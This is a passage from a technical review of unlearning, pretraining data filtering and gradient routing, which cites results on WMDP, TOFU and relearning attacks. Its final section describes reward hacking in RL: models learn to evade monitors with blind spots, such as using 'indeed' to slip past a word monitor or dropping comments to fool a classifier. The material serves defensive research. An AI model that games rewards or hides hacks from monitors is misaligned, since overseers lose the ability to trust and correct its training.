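A more direct remedy is to help the model solve the problem honestly. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when every answer in a group is wrong, a second model reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, then writes several hints that must not reveal the final answer or key intermediate results. The main model generates a new group of answers with each hint, and the most useful group replaces the failed one. Developers could use the same procedure after a filter discards a group's only rewarded answers. Unlike a hack whose gradient has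 been projected, a hinted answer is rewarded for solving the problem, but the developer needs a reference solution for the second model to use.

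## Unlearning with projected updates

Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a model after training, for example because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. The developer has forget data, whose content the model should lose, and retain data, whose content it should keep. The ideal result is the model that the same training would have produced without the forget data, which *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo et al., 2026) calls the gold model. Retraining a large language model from scratch to produce it takes too much compute, so unlearning methods start from the trained model and try to approximate the gold one.

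The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the forget data less likely, but it usually damages much else too. Developers therefore tend to use projection to remove the part of the forgetting update that would harm retained skills. This is the reverse of GRASP, which removes the unwanted part of a training gradient.

### Projecting against the retain gradient

*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies A-GEM's formula to unlearning, with retain data in place of remembered examples. It modifies the unlearning gradient, computed from forget data, only when that gradient conflicts with the retain gradient. Small batches make the retain gradient noisy, so GRU uses a running average of it over recent steps and caps the length of the final update.

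The researchers tested GRU on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns about these authors only during fine-tuning, so researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without some of them and compare the result with an unlearned model. The forgetting score is 0 when the two models match and falls further below 0 the more they differ. When the task was to forget 5% of the invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored −32.13 before unlearning, −16.93 after gradient ascent, and −3.52 after gradient ascent with GRU.

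Projection therefore brought the model closer to the gold one, even though its purpose is to protect the retain data. A likely reason is that plain gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that its answers were nothing like those of a model never trained on data about the authors. Its score for general usefulness fell to 0.00, compared with 0.60 for the retrained model.

How well GRU protects other knowledge depends on its retain data. In TOFU, the retain data describes other invented authors, but a developer would also want to keep science, history and everything else. Wang and colleagues also tried a variant without retain data that protects the rest of the forget set while removing each part of it. It kept a usefulness score of 0.53 but reached only −7.34 on forgetting.

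### One projection per retained example

An update can harm some retained examples even when it doesn't conflict with their average gradient. Suppose two retained examples have gradients (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the unlearning gradient is (0, 2, 1). The average retain gradient is (1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to the unlearning gradient, so GRU would not change the update. But the update would help the first example and harm the second by the same amount. Projecting out both retain gradients leaves (0, 0, 1), which affects neither example.

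*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) builds its method, OrthoGrad, on this idea. OrthoGrad computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch of retain data and projects the unlearning gradient away from all of them. It then adds some ordinary training on the retain batch and applies the result through LoRA. Unlike GRU, it projects regardless of the sign of the dot product.

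In the main test, Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model, had to stop transcribing one speaker. The table shows the percentage of words the model got wrong, averaged over five choices of speaker. GDR-GMA is an earlier method that projects averaged gradients.

| Method | New recordings of the forgotten speaker | Other people's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Average retain gradient, with LoRA | 63.3 | 41.2 |
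| Per-example gradients, with LoRA | 81.2 | 16.4 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5 | 14.0 |
| GDR-GMA | 94.8 | 32.5 |

Per-example projection protected other people's speech much better than projection against the average. It was also far more consistent, with the error on other speech having a standard deviation of 0.3 points between speakers, compared with 25.7 points for projection against the average.

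However, a model retrained without this speaker would probably transcribe them about as well as any other new voice, with around 11% errors. The unlearned model's 98.5% error rate means it has lost an ability that the retrained model would have. In a second test, closer to the original definition of unlearning, an image classifier had to forget 5,000 randomly chosen training images. Its accuracy on them fell from 79.0% to 70.0%, almost exactly its 69.8% accuracy on new images before unlearning. Accuracy on new images fell by only 2.2 points.

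### Why filtered updates still do damage

Sometimes a projected update still harms skills that the retain data should have protected. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) traces this to how a network computes its gradients. When the researchers made a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris", it also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

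For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation that enters the layer and the gradient that reaches its output during backpropagation. Much of both vectors is the same for any sentence about capitals, so an update built from them changes how the model handles capitals in general.

Sondej and Yang tried to filter out this damage with a control fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome". They masked, or left unchanged, the weights where unlearning the French fact would disrupt the Italian one. When they masked individual weights, the remaining damage to the Spanish fact was 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the French fact, "France's capital is Paris". Masking whole rows and columns of the matrix reduced this to 5%.

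Masking weights individually fails because the damage to one fact never exactly matches the damage to another. The gradient is a product of two vectors, so the damage is concentrated in certain rows and columns, but the affected weights within them differ from fact to fact. The 33% figure comes from masking, but Sondej and Yang expect projecting the update with A-GEM's formula to have the same weakness.

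Suppose the forget fact and two retained facts share an input activation x. The forget fact has output gradient (1, 1), and the retained facts have (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the developer projects only against the first retained fact, the update still contains (0, 1) times x, so the second changes as much as it would have without the projection. Removing x from the input side protects both retained facts. OrthoGrad would also protect both, but only if both were in the retain batch.

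### Removing shared directions before the update

CIR removes the shared parts of the two vectors before it multiplies them. It works on a model's MLP modules, the blocks thought to store most of its factual knowledge:

1. Run the forget text through the model, and record the activations entering each module and the gradients arriving at its output.
2. Compute the mean of each set of vectors and its principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most.
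3. Subtract from every vector its components along the mean and the leading directions. Sondej and Yang remove 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients.
4. Multiply the remaining vectors to form the weight update, and recompute the shared directions after each pass through the data.

Removing one input direction from the updates to a matrix with 4,096 outputs blocks 4,096 directions in parameter space, whereas projecting out a single gradient blocks only one. The method also needs no retain data, though Sondej and Yang got better results when they added some.

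CIR treats whatever the forget examples have most in common as irrelevant and keeps what is specific to each fact. GRASP assumes the opposite, that the strongest common direction is the unwanted trait. Both assumptions can be right, because a dangerous fact appears in few texts while a malicious persona can appear throughout a dataset. Sondej and Yang warn that CIR would need a better way to choose directions before it could remove tendencies such as deception, whose representations are common across training texts. If CIR were applied unchanged to reward hacking, it might discard from its updates the signal that the developer wants to remove from the model.

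### Protecting skills during safety training

The same property of weight matrices can protect a model's skills while it learns to refuse harmful requests. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, so adding Δ to the matrix doesn't change the layer's output for that input if Δx = 0. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply this condition to GRPO and call the method NSPO. NSPO collects each layer's inputs on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, finds the input directions that these examples hardly use, and restricts every safety gradient to those directions.

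Niu and colleagues trained two models on 11,000 safety prompts, with rewards from a safety classifier and no general training data. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Test | Llama3-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
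| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Olympiad problems | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

Capability barely changed, even on the hard mathematics problems. Safety training can reduce capability much more. W-DOOR, an existing method, lowered Qwen's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench to 15.0% but also lowered its GSM8K score to 57.9%. None of the 14 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmless questions that look dangerous, a common side effect of safety training.

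In an ablation of the projection, GRPO with no constraint made the models safe but less capable, while the usual KL penalty towards the original model preserved capability but lost much of the safety. NSPO made the models safe and preserved their capability. But this comparison used the KL penalty at its default weight, so a better-chosen weight might narrow the gap, as it did for PCGrad. Enlarging NSPO's protected sample from 500 examples to 2,000 improved capability but reduced safety, because fewer directions remained for the safety updates.

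*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition Δx = 0 to handle a series of deletion requests. Its method, COP, stores the main input directions of each forget set and removes those directions from all later updates, including those from ordinary training on retain data. This prevents later updates from restoring deleted content or reducing capability further by deleting it again.

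On TOFU, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a usefulness score of 0.60 before unlearning. After five unlearning requests, the score was 0.16 with gradient ascent alone and 0.46 with gradient ascent plus COP. The version with COP also reproduced much more of the text it was meant to forget, though gradient ascent alone had removed that text partly by breaking the model. Adding COP to NPO, a gentler forgetting loss, raised usefulness from 0.50 to 0.53 and reduced the share of this text that the model reproduced from 63% to 56%.

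The protected space can only grow. COP adds up to 256 directions per layer for each request, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could have no unprotected directions left after eight requests. Belieni and colleagues also point out that the condition has to hold for the final weight change. In their experiments, they projected the gradient before Adam rescaled it, so the protection was only approximate.

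### Projection as a way to choose samples

GRACE combines projection with filtering. It is for developers who have a few examples of the unwanted content and a large mixed dataset, but don't know which samples to forget or which to use as retain data.

GRACE averages the gradients of the known examples to get a forget direction, then picks a small forget set whose gradients together approximate that direction. For every sample outside the pool of forget candidates, it subtracts the gradient's component along the forget direction, groups the samples by what is left, and picks representatives from each group to form a retain set. An existing unlearning method then trains on the two sets. GRACE uses the projected gradients only to choose the retain set, so training on a retained sample still uses its whole gradient, including the component along the forget direction.

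Bushipaka and colleagues hid 200 questions about dangerous biology among 20,000 medical examples and gave GRACE 20 of them to start from. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE found 82% of the rest, compared with 62% for RASLIK, which ranks samples by the cosine between gradients. On a second dataset, with 100 passages about Harry Potter among 15,000 general instructions, GRACE found 47%, about the same as a simple text-similarity search. GRACE's selections gave the most useful model in six of the eight combinations of four unlearning methods and two models.

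The projection step seems to help forgetting more than usefulness. With one unlearning method, SimNPO, leaving it out lowered the forgetting score from 0.95 to 0.91 on biology and from 0.96 to 0.93 on Harry Potter, while usefulness rose marginally. With another, RMU, leaving it out made little difference. Projection may help forgetting because, without it, GRACE picks more retain samples that resemble the forget data, and training on them teaches some of the content back. GRACE did not compare its models with a gold model, so it is unclear how close they came to one, with or without projection.

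### Whether the knowledge comes back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so unlearning has to survive further training. In a common test, the developer unlearns a set of facts, an attacker fine-tunes the model on 80% of them, and researchers test it on the other 20%. If unlearning removed the test facts from the model, fine-tuning on the other facts should not bring them back.

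In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Guessing would score about 25%. They compared two forgetting losses, each with and without CIR. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget text towards a random vector. MLP Breaking, which Sondej and Yang designed for CIR, pushes the MLP outputs away from their original directions.

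| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | MMLU after cyber unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.7 |

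Without CIR, both losses seemed to work until the attack restored most of the knowledge. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking made the forgetting much more durable and preserved more general knowledge. With RMU, CIR preserved general knowledge but hardly slowed relearning, so removing shared directions is not enough by itself to make forgetting last.

Sondej and Yang explain why unlearning that protects a model's skills can also last. They attacked 50 unlearned models and found that fine-tuning reversed only the forgetting that occurred after the loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%. If unlearning breaks a general concept, fine-tuning on the attacker's data, which also contains that concept, repairs it for every fact that depends on it.

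Xiao and colleagues express the same idea mathematically. In a simplified model of training, the fraction of a change that relearning reverses along one direction is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. By the time an attacker has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only about 2%. Their addition to CIR, called MCU, removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the forgetting loss, so the loss acts on the slower ones. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, relearned accuracy on the cyber questions was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

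Other tests find the same weakness in most methods. *BLUR* (2025) reports that even fine-tuning on harmless general text can restore some unlearned biosecurity knowledge, and that more returns when the text overlaps more with the forget data. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy to below 40%, near the guessing level of 35%, but five passes through similar data raised it to about 50%. Accuracy stayed below 40% with a method that projects the model's internal representations. Forgetting can also last without projection. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model unlearned five topics with a method called JensUn. After being retrained on two of them, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. The main experiments on GRU, OrthoGrad, COP and GRACE did not include relearning, so it is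 unknown how well their forgetting lasts.

The fairest comparison is with a gold model, which is retrained without the target content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that harmless fine-tuning should ideally not restore that content in a gold model, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it. Nobody retrained Llama-3.1-8B without the WMDP facts, so the guessing level has to stand in for the gold model. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU comes close to that level on biology, at 26.4%, and is further away on cyber, at 31.6%. Lucky guessing may explain part of the remaining gap. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cyber questions where the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others.

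*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) includes models trained on filtered data, for small language and arithmetic tasks. It trains a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the unlearned model, which makes the forgetting more robust. This fits the theorem on subliminal learning, which guarantees that hidden traits transfer only if teacher and student share a starting point. In these experiments, the new network trained for as many steps as the original. A developer could filter the data and retrain from scratch with the same amount of training, but would first have to find the forget samples.

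## Pretraining on partly labelled dangerous text

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge that a model already has, and further training often restores it. A developer who builds a model from scratch can instead try to keep that knowledge out during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. The samples at this stage are documents, and there are far too many to label completely. Some dangerous documents will reach the model unflagged, so the success of a method depends partly on what the model learns from them.

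### Filtering out biology that could help build a weapon

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their full filter has two stages. The first passes any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which clears about 92% of the collection. The second uses a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Both stages together take less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

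Filtering the first 500 billion tokens with the keyword list alone removed 8.4% of the documents. The last 50 billion tokens came from higher-quality sources and were filtered in two ways. The strong filter again used only keywords and removed 9.4% of documents, while the weak filter added the classifier and removed 5.0%.

Neither filter noticeably reduced performance on common sense, language or academic subjects outside biology. This result doesn't cover biology, where such a broad filter is most likely to remove useful text. On WMDP's biology questions, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice versions, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for picking an option.

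O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of dangerous biology over 10,000 steps. The models resisted learning this material much better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the dangerous knowledge.

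A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on research abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on a dangerous topic, prevented this, but it stopped working once an attacker also fine-tuned the model.

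O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. This fits Rosser and Lee's failure to filter out habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Results vary even for knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This preserved useful abilities but lowered accuracy on a test of harmful ones by only 33% relative to chance.

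A filter can also flag many harmless documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of dangerous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. For every 98 dangerous documents it catches, it therefore flags about 125 harmless ones. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless documents but miss more dangerous ones.

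### Giving dangerous text its own parameters

Gradient routing keeps the flagged documents and controls which parameters they can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024) as a way to confine a capability to a chosen part of a network and then delete that part. Ward and colleagues have since adapted it to reinforcement learning.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, they reserve a few parameters in every layer for the dangerous subject. They label documents as dangerous or safe where a classifier is confident, and leave the rest unlabelled.

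| Documents | Removable parameters | Kept parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | Updated | Gradient set to zero |
| Unlabelled | Updated | Updated |
| Labelled safe | Switched off | Updated |

After training, they set all the removable parameters to zero. Switching these off for safe documents during training trains the kept parameters to work without them.

SGTM lets the developer leave doubtful documents unlabelled and still train on them, whereas a filter must either keep or discard them. The developer can then reserve the "dangerous" label for clear cases, which should mean fewer harmless documents are labelled dangerous by mistake.

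### Masking is a projection onto chosen coordinates

Setting some entries of a gradient to zero is a special case of gradient projection. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the coordinate axes of the kept parameters, each a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. They have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so the usual formula gives

g' = g − (g·e₁)e₁ − … − (g·eₙ)eₙ

Each dot product g·eⱼ is one entry of g, so each subtraction sets that entry to zero. If a labelled document has the gradient (2, 3, 1) and the first two entries belong to kept parameters, the projected gradient is (0, 0, 1).

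SGTM applies this projection to individual documents, based on their labels. It multiplies a labelled document's gradient by zero for the kept parameters, as if a filter had discarded the document, and applies the gradient in full to the removable parameters. Removing those parameters therefore removes everything the document taught directly, including anything useful. If a dangerous virology paper also explains some statistics, projecting out an estimated unwanted direction might preserve what the model learned about statistics, but SGTM removes both.

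In exchange, SGTM doesn't require the developer to estimate an unwanted direction, unlike GRASP. It chooses the directions before training, which then puts the dangerous knowledge in them. Adam's rescaling also can't bring back what SGTM has removed, because a gradient entry of zero stays zero when rescaled.

If every document were labelled correctly, the kept parameters would receive the same gradients under SGTM as under filtering, because dangerous documents would not update them and the removable parameters would be off for all other documents. Any advantage of SGTM over filtering must therefore come from unlabelled documents, which use both sets of parameters.

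Cloud and colleagues' original version is not an exact projection of this kind, because it blocks gradients at a layer's activations, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, and it lets labelled text update some of the kept weights. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, described below, a full training run with this version ended with losses similar to those a run with a simple filter had reached after 20% of training.

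### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. They aimed to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer, and varied the share of Spanish stories left unlabelled.

With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish about as well as SGTM. But when the labels missed 1% of the Spanish text, about 7 million tokens, the filtered model learned noticeably more Spanish, while SGTM still removed it almost as well as a perfect filter. The SGTM model was worse at English, though, performing about as well as the imperfectly filtered model had 80% of the way through its training.

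A model that learns less of everything will also learn less Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues plotted Spanish loss against English loss at checkpoints throughout training. At any given English loss, the SGTM model had a higher Spanish loss than the model whose filter had missed 1%. SGTM therefore does more than slow down learning in general, but a developer with a fixed budget would still get better English from the filter.

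They also measured leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in training. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

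The true leakage may be higher. Deleting parameters can make Spanish words extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if the model retains some knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by retraining a simple adjustment to the model's output scores, but they did not correct the leakage figures.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In their second test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. This is a more realistic test of missed labels because articles about medicine or chemistry can also contain biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

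The table shows the "compute penalty" for each subject. A penalty of 95% means that a model trained on everything would need 95% less computation than its full training run to do equally well. A negative penalty means that it would need more computation than its full run.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
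| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. The strict filter's 67% penalty is the closest result here to signal starvation, because the filter removed nearly all the text from which the model could have learned medicine and chemistry. SGTM's higher biology loss was spread across many words, which suggests that SGTM did not just suppress a few terms. Repeating the experiment with military history and warfare as the unwanted subject gave similar results.

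Compared with filtering, SGTM's penalty is larger than 5%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology that was removed. On general knowledge, the weakly filtered model matched an ordinary model trained with 110% of the computation, and the SGTM model matched one trained with 95%. Using SGTM instead of the weak filter was therefore equivalent to losing about 14% of the computation.

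Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they performed as well on biology as a model trained on everything. This took only 50 steps for the model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the previous section. It took 325 steps for the weakly filtered model and 350 each for the SGTM and strictly filtered models. Over those 350 steps, the SGTM model was trained on 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original training set.

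Part of this resistance could come from SGTM's weaker general knowledge, since a weaker model may relearn any subject more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues started the filtered models from earlier checkpoints that matched SGTM's general knowledge, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weak filter. SGTM's biology knowledge improved faster at first, so some of it had probably been removed only superficially.

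### Why unlabelled text might go to the removable parameters

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Training on labelled documents first builds features in the removable parameters. When the model trains on a similar unlabelled document, these features help it predict the text, so its error is smaller and the kept parameters change less.

A model with two parameters shows how this could work. Suppose its prediction is a + b, where a is kept and b is removable, both start at 0, and the correct answer is 1. Each dangerous document increases b in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. Only unlabelled documents also increase a. If a share u of the dangerous documents is unlabelled, a grows u times as fast as b, and learning stops when a + b = 1. This gives

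a = u / (1 + u)

With half the documents unlabelled, a ends at 1/3, and with a fifth unlabelled, it ends at 1/6. A filtered model has no b, so a would eventually reach 1 however few documents the filter missed. A large model is much more complicated, but the example shows why the removable parameters must be active on unlabelled text.

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues supports this last point. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, but it also did more damage to performance on other stories. DEMix, an earlier method that gives each subject a separate module, failed unless every label was present. Its removable module is inactive on unlabelled text, so it cannot reduce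 what the other parameters learn from that text.

Cloud and colleagues also found that routing a few words can affect related ones. When they sent the gradients for "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations, that dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They then deleted the reserved units, fine-tuned the model on general text and retrained it on two dangerous documents. Its loss on dangerous biology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on general text was 0.03 higher. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement barely changed the biology figure.

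Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They gave a trained SGTM model Spanish and English stories without masking anything and measured the length of each gradient relative to the parameters it would change. For the removable parameters, Spanish stories produced far larger relative gradients than English ones. For the kept parameters, the two languages produced relative gradients of similar size, which does not by itself explain the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates also matters. The model had already learned from perfectly labelled Spanish, so the measurement shows how new Spanish text would affect its parameters once it knows the language, but not how it would come to store that knowledge there if labels were missing.

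### Whether routing is worth its cost

Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives three reasons to prefer routing. Routing tolerates missed labels, one training run can produce models with different capabilities, and developers can study how a model uses dangerous knowledge by partly switching off the relevant parameters. The first reason relies on absorption. Nardo argues that training does not push a model to store a dangerous fact a second time if the removable parameters already supply it, provided those parameters have enough room for the knowledge.

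One commenter doubted this because gradients from unlabelled text pass back through the removable parameters to earlier layers, and could teach those layers the same knowledge. The commenter gave a 63% chance that the model would still learn a significant amount, and suggested blocking this backward flow. SGTM blocks updates to the kept layers only for labelled text, so the objection still applies to unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues later found low leakage, which is evidence against a large effect, at least in small models trained to separate two languages.

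The second argument is weaker for standard SGTM. The model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, so a trusted biologist would gain little from the full model. Looser masking lowered this penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%, below the 95% for weak filtering. A developer may not be able to get both a full model that knows the subject well and a reduced one that knows very little of it.

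Routing also takes more work than filtering. Cloud and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to which text they routed, where they sent it and how strongly they masked it. A developer who wants only one safe model and has nearly complete labels would probably do better to filter.

### Larger models and several subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for producing several models at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every dangerous subject. Training on labelled text about a subject always updates that subject's modules, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Developers can later delete any combination of modules.

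The experiments used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a specialised skill. GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training computation. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning method MaxEnt.

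In this experiment, labelled dangerous text updated the rest of the model half the time, so GRAM's masking was much looser than SGTM's. Roland and colleagues varied this share in a small model trained on children's stories. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. Raising the share from zero to 100% raised the score from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.69 to 0.89 on the removed topics. Letting labelled text update the rest of the model more often therefore improves general performance, but the model also retains more knowledge of the removed topics.

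With complete labels, the simpler method of training a model on filtered data and then adding a separate LoRA adapter for each dangerous subject did about as well as GRAM. But performance fell when several adapters were active at once, while GRAM's modules worked well together. A single GRAM training run with four modules can therefore give 16 combinations.

The methods differed more when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM scored 0.60 on the dangerous subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering scored 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but did not test this directly.

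They also compared GRAM with filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found similar results at every size. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, but Roland and colleagues caution in their summary that the larger models still had more knowledge of it in absolute terms. This test used all the labels, so it does not show whether absorption works in the larger models. The researchers also ran each model of 2 billion parameters or more only once.

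Another open question is what happens when missed labels follow a pattern. Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, so each document with a hidden label resembled some labelled ones. A real classifier might miss a whole category, such as dangerous instructions written in slang. If the removable parameters do not help the model predict such text, they cannot absorb what the model learns from it. The virology experiment with 20 words suggests that absorption can extend beyond the labelled examples, but it does not show how far.

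Routing has the same weakness as filtering, in that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. In a forum discussion, Roland and colleagues reply that the developer of a closed model could still monitor the prompt, and that the attacker would need to supply a lot of text. That defence does not help with a model that anyone can download.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models, and warns that dangerous skills may overlap too much with general knowledge for any method to remove them cleanly. For example, making a vaccine and making a weapon require some of the same virology. Projection has the same problem when the task and the unwanted behaviour point in similar directions.

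## Sending flagged rollouts to removable parameters

The pretraining experiments hid labels at random, but a monitor for reward hacking may miss the same kind of hack every time. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues introduced a form of gradient routing for reinforcement learning and tested it with monitors that have such blind spots. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), still rewards rollouts (the answers a model writes during training) that the monitor flags as hacks, but lets them change only parameters that the developer later deletes.

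### When a monitor always misses the same hack

In one of Ward and colleagues' toy environments, a model earns 1 point for correctly answering a simple question. On questions about colour, it also earns 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" that it uses, up to 0.3. The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" therefore both earn 1.1 points, but the monitor flags only the first.

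Suppose a group of four contains two plain correct answers, one answer with "actually" and one with "indeed". The table gives their GRPO advantages. The last row describes a later group, with three plain answers and one with "indeed".

| Treatment | Plain | "Actually" | "Indeed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Filtering | −0.71 | dropped | +1.41 |
| Penalty of 10 | +0.57 | −1.73 | +0.59 |
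| Penalty of 10, once "actually" has disappeared | −0.58 | – | +1.73 |

Filtering increases the advantage of "indeed" because it removes the only other answer with the same reward. With a penalty of 10, the size used in this environment, "indeed" and the plain answers at first get almost the same advantage, because the penalty dominates the standard deviation. But the penalty soon eliminates "actually". The remaining rewards differ by only 0.1, and GRPO turns that difference into a large advantage by dividing by their small standard deviation.

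Random errors do less harm than systematic ones, because a monitor that misses a random tenth of hacks still lowers the average reward for every kind of hack. This may be why monitors with random errors did at least as well as more accurate probes and judges in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Models penalised by the probes and judges learned to evade them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that if breaking a rule earns more on average than obeying it, even after penalties, training favours breaking it, and further training can make the model better at avoiding detection.

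A monitor can also start missing hacks during training. *HACKTRACE* (2026) used a simple word-frequency classifier to set the penalty for hacks by Qwen3-8B. Among answers that passed the tests, the classifier at first scored a random hack above a random honest answer 96% of the time, but by step 240 it did so only 14% of the time. By then, the hacks contained few comments and made up 46% of the passing answers. A different monitor that was not used in the reward still flagged 96% of these hacks. Penalties based on this second kind of monitor could prevent hacking if they were strong enough, with hacking at 0% late in a 360-step run.

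### How GRAFT works

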